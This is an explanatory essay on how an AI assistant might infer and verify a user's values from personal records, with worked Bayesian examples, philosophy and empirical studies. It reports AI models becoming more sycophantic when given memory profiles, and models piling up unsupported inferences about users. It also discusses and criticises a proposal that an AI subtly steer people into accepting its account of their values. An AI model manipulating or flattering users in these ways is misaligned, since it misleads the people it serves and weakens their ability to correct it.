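No record can prove what Hanne values, but her assistant still has to answer the client who wants to meet at half past five. It has to act on uncertain evidence and let her correct it when it is wrong. Jurors face a similar problem when witnesses contradict one another. A sensible juror gives little weight to testimony that the witness would probably have given even if it were false.

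### Three witnesses

Suppose the system has to judge whether Hanne puts her family before her career. It begins undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, and follows Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false

Her diary contains the sentence "Family comes first". Her log shows that she missed dinner on eleven evenings in a month. In her answers to phone prompts, she usually rates helping people she cares about above doing better than others. With invented percentages, the calculation looks like this:

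| Evidence | Chance if family comes first | Chance if career comes first | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary sentence | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Eleven missed dinners | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Ratings in the moment | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |

The odds become 1.5 × 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.2, or a probability of 55%. The diary sentence helps little, because most people who put their careers first would write it too. The missed dinners count against the claim but don't refute it, since a devoted mother can have a bad month or a frightening boss.

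The result changes a good deal if the system misjudges the diary or overlooks a connection between two records:

| Assumption | Odds | Probability that family comes first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 × 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.2 | 55% |
| Only 10% of career-first people would write the sentence | 9 × 0.4 × 2.0 = 7.2 | 88% |
| She writes it four times, and each counts separately | 1.5⁴ × 0.4 × 2.0 = 4.05 | 80% |
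| The diary and the ratings share a bias | 1.5 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.72 | 42% |

Out of 100 people who put their careers first, 60 write the sentence and 30 give the family-minded ratings. If the same wish to be a good daughter biases both records, all 30 may be among the 60. The chance of such ratings from a career-first person who wrote the sentence is then 30 in 60, or 50%, so the likelihood ratio for the ratings falls from 2.0 to 1.2, assuming the sentence and the ratings remain unrelated among people who put family first. The ratings are as accurate as before, but they add less because the system already counted much of the same evidence when it read the sentence.

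The method also accounts for values that a person doesn't mention. The language model in Yun and colleagues' study gave such values low scores. But if Hanne would be equally unlikely to write about national security whether or not she cared about it, its absence from her diary has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the estimate of how much she values it.

A developer could estimate the percentages from other people who kept all three records, but would first need to know which of them really put their families first. The assistant should therefore give Hanne the range from 42% to 88%, with the assumption behind each figure. If it gave her only 55%, she couldn't tell how much of the answer came from the developer.

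### Which Hanne should the assistant serve?

Some conflicts would remain even with better percentages. Hanne reported boredom at ten past three that Sunday and wrote "Lovely afternoon with Dad" that night, and both reports may have been accurate. Daniel Kahneman distinguishes an experiencing self, which lives through the afternoon, from a remembering self, which judges it afterwards. Hanne's resolutions to be home by six belong to what we could call an aspiring self, the person she is trying to be.

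An assistant that served the experiencing self would shorten the visits to her father. One that served the remembering self would make sure they ended well, and one that served the aspiring self might add a session on Wednesdays. Developers can't use a likelihood ratio to choose between these plans, because none of the records is mistaken. If they don't choose deliberately, the system will usually follow the record with the most data, which is normally the log.

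The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives a reason to favour the aspiring self in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He points out that people have desires about their own desires. Two addicts may crave a drug equally, but one wishes the craving would stop controlling him and the other is content with it. Frankfurt thinks the first addict has identified with his desire to abstain and so made it more truly his own. By this standard, an assistant should help Hanne stop checking her email at eleven at night, however regularly she does it.

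Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, and asked what gives it special authority. Hanne may wish that work mattered less to her, and also resent that wish because she got it from her mother. If a higher desire always wins, we would have to ask what she wants to want to want, and so on. Frankfurt answers that the series stops when a person commits herself decisively. That may be true of people, but a decisive commitment is hard to detect in a diary whose writer makes the same resolution four times a month.

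Other philosophers appeal to what a person would want under better conditions. Peter Railton argues in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for someone is roughly what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want them to want. This account handles mistaken forecasts well. A fully informed Hanne would know that running the department means budgets and staff rotas, and would advise the actual Hanne to stay with bridges.

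But the adviser may be too different from the person she advises. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that anyone could know what all their possible lives would be like from the inside and still be someone whose verdict had authority over the person they started as. A version of Hanne who vividly knew what it was like to be a department head, a hermit and a sea swimmer might find bath time trivial. A system also can't interview this adviser. It has to simulate her, and it will fill the gaps with its developer's idea of clear thinking.

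### One ranking from many small ones

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's values. In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong set out a more constructive plan that begins with partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect within a person's own mental picture of the world, as in "I wish I was rich", and is weighted by how strongly the person feels it. The proof doesn't rule out this approach, because it covers only behaviour, and mental pictures are part of how someone thinks. Armstrong openly states that he is assuming these comparisons should count as preferences.

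A system would draw out a person's preferences with short hypothetical questions that leave them in an ordinary frame of mind, since a long conversation could create new preferences. It would give less weight to answers about extreme situations. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up according to their weights. For example, someone may want to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected. If that expectation is wrong, the system would keep happiness and respect as preferences but advise against the date.

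Preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, can raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Suppose Hanne's wish to be home tonight has a weight of 3 and her wish to finish a drawing has a weight of 4, so she should stay at work. But she also wishes that work had less hold on her. If this wish reduces the drawing's weight by 40%, to 2.4, she should go home, but if it reduces the weight by only 20%, to 3.2, she should still stay. The dispute between Frankfurt and Watson is now about how large the reduction should be, so an engineer can at least see where the disputed judgement enters the program.

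The system constructs a ranking, and Armstrong doesn't claim that this would discover Hanne's true values. Other reasonable methods would give somewhat different rankings, and he hopes that all of them would avoid disasters. The ranking isn't idealised, so a selfish person would get a selfish one. Critics doubt that ordinary machine learning could extend small comparisons to unfamiliar cases when people themselves don't know how to.

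Hanne might find another part of the plan more troubling. Armstrong expects people to reject a machine's announcement of what they really prefer, and considers letting the AI subtly steer them towards accepting it. If the AI steers Hanne into accepting its account of her values, her acceptance is no evidence that the account is right. His other suggestion, to involve the person in building the ranking, is much better.

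*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and notes that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes Armstrong's later work on how an AI should extend a concept when circumstances change. Hanne's assistant would face this problem if she started working from home. She would be in the house by six every day, but possibly behind a closed door, and the assistant would have to work out what she had meant by "home".

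*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic. If a preference only results from something the person cares about more, a system might do better to ask about that directly.

### Asking better questions

Records can help a system choose its questions. Asking Hanne "Does your family come first?" would reveal little, because she will probably say yes whether or not it does. Her log shows many late calls, so the assistant could instead ask whether she would let a colleague take them for a month, along with the credit for the bridge. Suppose 70% of people who put family first would agree, and 20% of people who put their careers first. If the assistant's initial probability that Hanne puts family first is 55%, a yes raises it to 81% and a no lowers it to 31%.

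Gwern's proposal to query the user when several copies of a model disagree follows the same principle. But the assistant should save its questions for cases where Hanne's answer would change what it does, so it may not need to ask which colour of folder she prefers, even if it is very unsure. It may also be unsure because she is. She may then make up an answer on the spot, and the assistant should treat that answer as provisional.

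A system can also show people an inference together with the evidence for it. In Yun and colleagues' study, one woman had rated care for nature 5 out of 6, and the model had rated it 2. When she saw the mismatch, she said that she did care but wasn't doing much about it. Her explanation separated caring from acting, a distinction the questionnaire had missed, so neither score was simply wrong.

A thumbs-down button would not have captured that distinction. If the assistant infers that Hanne puts work before her family, she might want to say that she had left her laptop on, that she stayed late out of fear, that the inference is true and she is content with it, or that it is true and she wants to change. The man who agreed that cooking competed with his research, but not that this was bad, also needed to answer those two points separately.

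If Hanne's corrections always override the other evidence, the system learns only how she sees herself, but if they count no more than any other record, she may never be able to fix a mistaken profile. A reasonable compromise is to let her corrections decide what the assistant does but not what it predicts. When she says that evenings are for her family, it should decline the meeting at half past five. It can still predict that she would have accepted, and tell her so if she asks.

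### From a choice to a values card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces an interview that turns choices into explicit statements of value. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy matters to them beyond the choice of restaurant, so only that criterion expresses a value.

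A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what a person pays attention to when making such a choice. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a time they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. It then checks which criteria the person considers part of living well and writes them on a "values card", which the person can edit.

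The cards are more specific than words such as "honesty". In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) describes three people who all value honesty. One notices whether a statement feels right in their body, another whether listeners will take it too strongly, and a third whether rigorous methods support it. These become three different cards.

Hanne might start with "Family comes first" and, when the chatbot asks for an example, describe leaving a site meeting to take her father to his therapist. Her card might mention the moments when he finds a word without help, and whether people are hurrying him. These details are far more useful to an assistant than a high score for benevolence. The assistant could move the appointment by an hour, but it shouldn't send him in a taxi with a driver who might hurry him.

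Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three contentious requests, such as a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. The process took a median of 15 minutes, 97% of participants ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. People who began with ideological slogans were just as likely as others to feel that the result expressed what they cared about.

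These participants said how a chatbot should treat a stranger, which is easier than deciding what to give up in their own lives. The interview also filters out motives that people don't consider part of living well. Someone who often works late to impress colleagues is unlikely to leave with a card about that. The cards are therefore better evidence of what Hanne would endorse than of what she will do. The study combined many people's cards to guide a shared model. When it appeared, Klingefjord and colleagues were still training a model on a larger collection and did not know whether users would prefer it.

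### Why "that's so me" is weak evidence

People can feel well represented even by descriptions that have nothing to do with them. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test, then handed them all the same profile, telling each student it was individual. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, and it is strongest with vague, mostly flattering statements that are true of nearly everyone.

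The Barnum effect still occurs. Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin gave 2,269 psychology students a fake online test before their first course on psychological measurement. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* reports that 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test* reproduces one statement from the feedback, that the reader is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved.

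Labelling a prediction as AI doesn't make people more sceptical of it. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people play an investment game, then showed them fictitious predictions about their investing, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. In the analysis's baseline group, which received flattering predictions, the AI version scored 5.10 out of 7 for validity. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones, whatever their supposed source. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) connects such belief to the Barnum effect and warns that an assistant's praise could sway a doctor's decisions.

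Lee and colleagues tested made-up predictions rather than profiles that a model had written from a person's own records. Yun and colleagues came closer to testing such profiles when they had participants rate answers based on random values, which contained no information about the person. Participants' "like me" ratings of these answers were still about 70% as far above the scale's minimum of 1 as their ratings of answers based on their own chats.

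A profile from a real diary could be even more persuasive, because its accurate details would make its guesses more believable. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as choosing a gift. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person had no support in the facts. For example, a model given an engineer who climbs and has a clumsy cat might infer that the person is single and likes indie rock. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 27% for the most concrete task to 59% for the most imaginative, partly because some tasks, such as describing the person's flat, can't be done from three facts without making things up.

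Asking the models to check their own claims was only partly useful. Each model identified its weaker claims moderately well, but the models that flagged the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most unsupported claims, though this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. One model classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge counted 49%.

### Harder tests

A decoy test would show whether Hanne recognises herself or just likes the description. She reads five profiles, her own and those of four other engineers with children and ageing parents, and tries to pick hers. The researcher first has to remove any mention of the bridges and the stroke, or Hanne will recognise the facts and not the values. Each person has a one in five chance of guessing correctly, so the chance of at least six out of ten people doing so by luck is less than 1 in 100. Profiles of similar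 people make better decoys than the opposite profiles that Yun and colleagues used, which participants found easy to reject.

The system can be tested without relying on Hanne's opinion of it by having it predict choices she made that were hidden from it. *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation (Guardian Angels)* proposes recording a person's screen continuously, then hiding part of a session and having a model predict which of ten tweets they clicked. The project had about eight hours of recordings and no results when the proposal appeared. Clicks are plentiful, but many reflect curiosity or habit. A few dozen decisions in which Hanne gave up money, sleep or credit would be better evidence of her values, especially those where her diary and her log lead to different predictions.

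Researchers should also ask the same question twice, a few weeks apart and in different words. They could mention her father first one time and the bridge first the other. If her answer flips, she may have no settled view on the question, and the system shouldn't get credit for matching either answer.

Hanne's sister and a colleague could also describe her. Simine Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, found that people were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, while friends were better judges of qualities such as intelligence, about which people like to flatter themselves. Generosity may be more like intelligence than anxiety. But informants have their own interests, so a sister who wants Saturdays free may underrate how much Hanne cares.

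The most demanding test is whether people endorse the system's inferences about them after a delay. A researcher shows people a random half of the inferences, holds back the rest, and has them rate the full set three months later. High ratings for the inferences they had not seen before would be good evidence for the system. If people agree mainly with the ones they were shown earlier, the system has probably changed how they describe themselves.

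### When the assistant becomes part of the record

That possibility becomes more serious when an assistant stores personal context about its user, because that context can make the assistant more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models respond to personal dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with and without a student's chat history. Another model judged whether each response acknowledged any fault on the user's part.

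A memory profile, which summarizes what a system has learned about the user, increased overly agreeable responses by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but didn't change significantly with the profile. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either, so the effect is not inevitable. Some of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user, since Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user.

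Jain and colleagues also found that a model's explanations of politics drifted towards the user's views only when the model could work out what those views were. An assistant that understands Hanne better may therefore be more likely to repeat her views back to her. *OP-Bench* (2026) likewise found that models used more deferential and agreeing language when they had access to memories of the user, although its prompt also told them to act as the user's friend.

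Now suppose that Hanne's assistant begins a message with "Since your family comes first" when it gives that a probability of only 55%. She doesn't object, because it is a nice thing to hear. If the system gives her lack of objection the same weight as another diary sentence, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, five such exchanges raise the probability from 55% to 90%, although she has done nothing new. The assistant then declines more late meetings for her, so the log shows her at home in the evenings and her diary mentions more bath times, which looks like independent confirmation.

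Stored guesses may also be hard to remove. In a small trial with two invented users, Sun and colleagues found that 9 of the 12 models accumulated inferences over eight rounds of conversation, typically 5 to 15 more each round. The five models that accumulated them fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier inferences. The models had been instructed to preserve what they already had, so the trial mostly shows what happens when developers give that instruction.

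The assistant can no longer use Hanne's evenings at home as evidence that it was right about her, though she may be happy with the result and it may have helped her become the person she wanted to be. To keep some independent evidence, it would have to label every entry that followed one of its suggestions and preserve what she wrote before it made any. With her permission, it could also leave her calendar alone on a few randomly chosen evenings each month and record what she does, though she would probably miss some bath times as a result.
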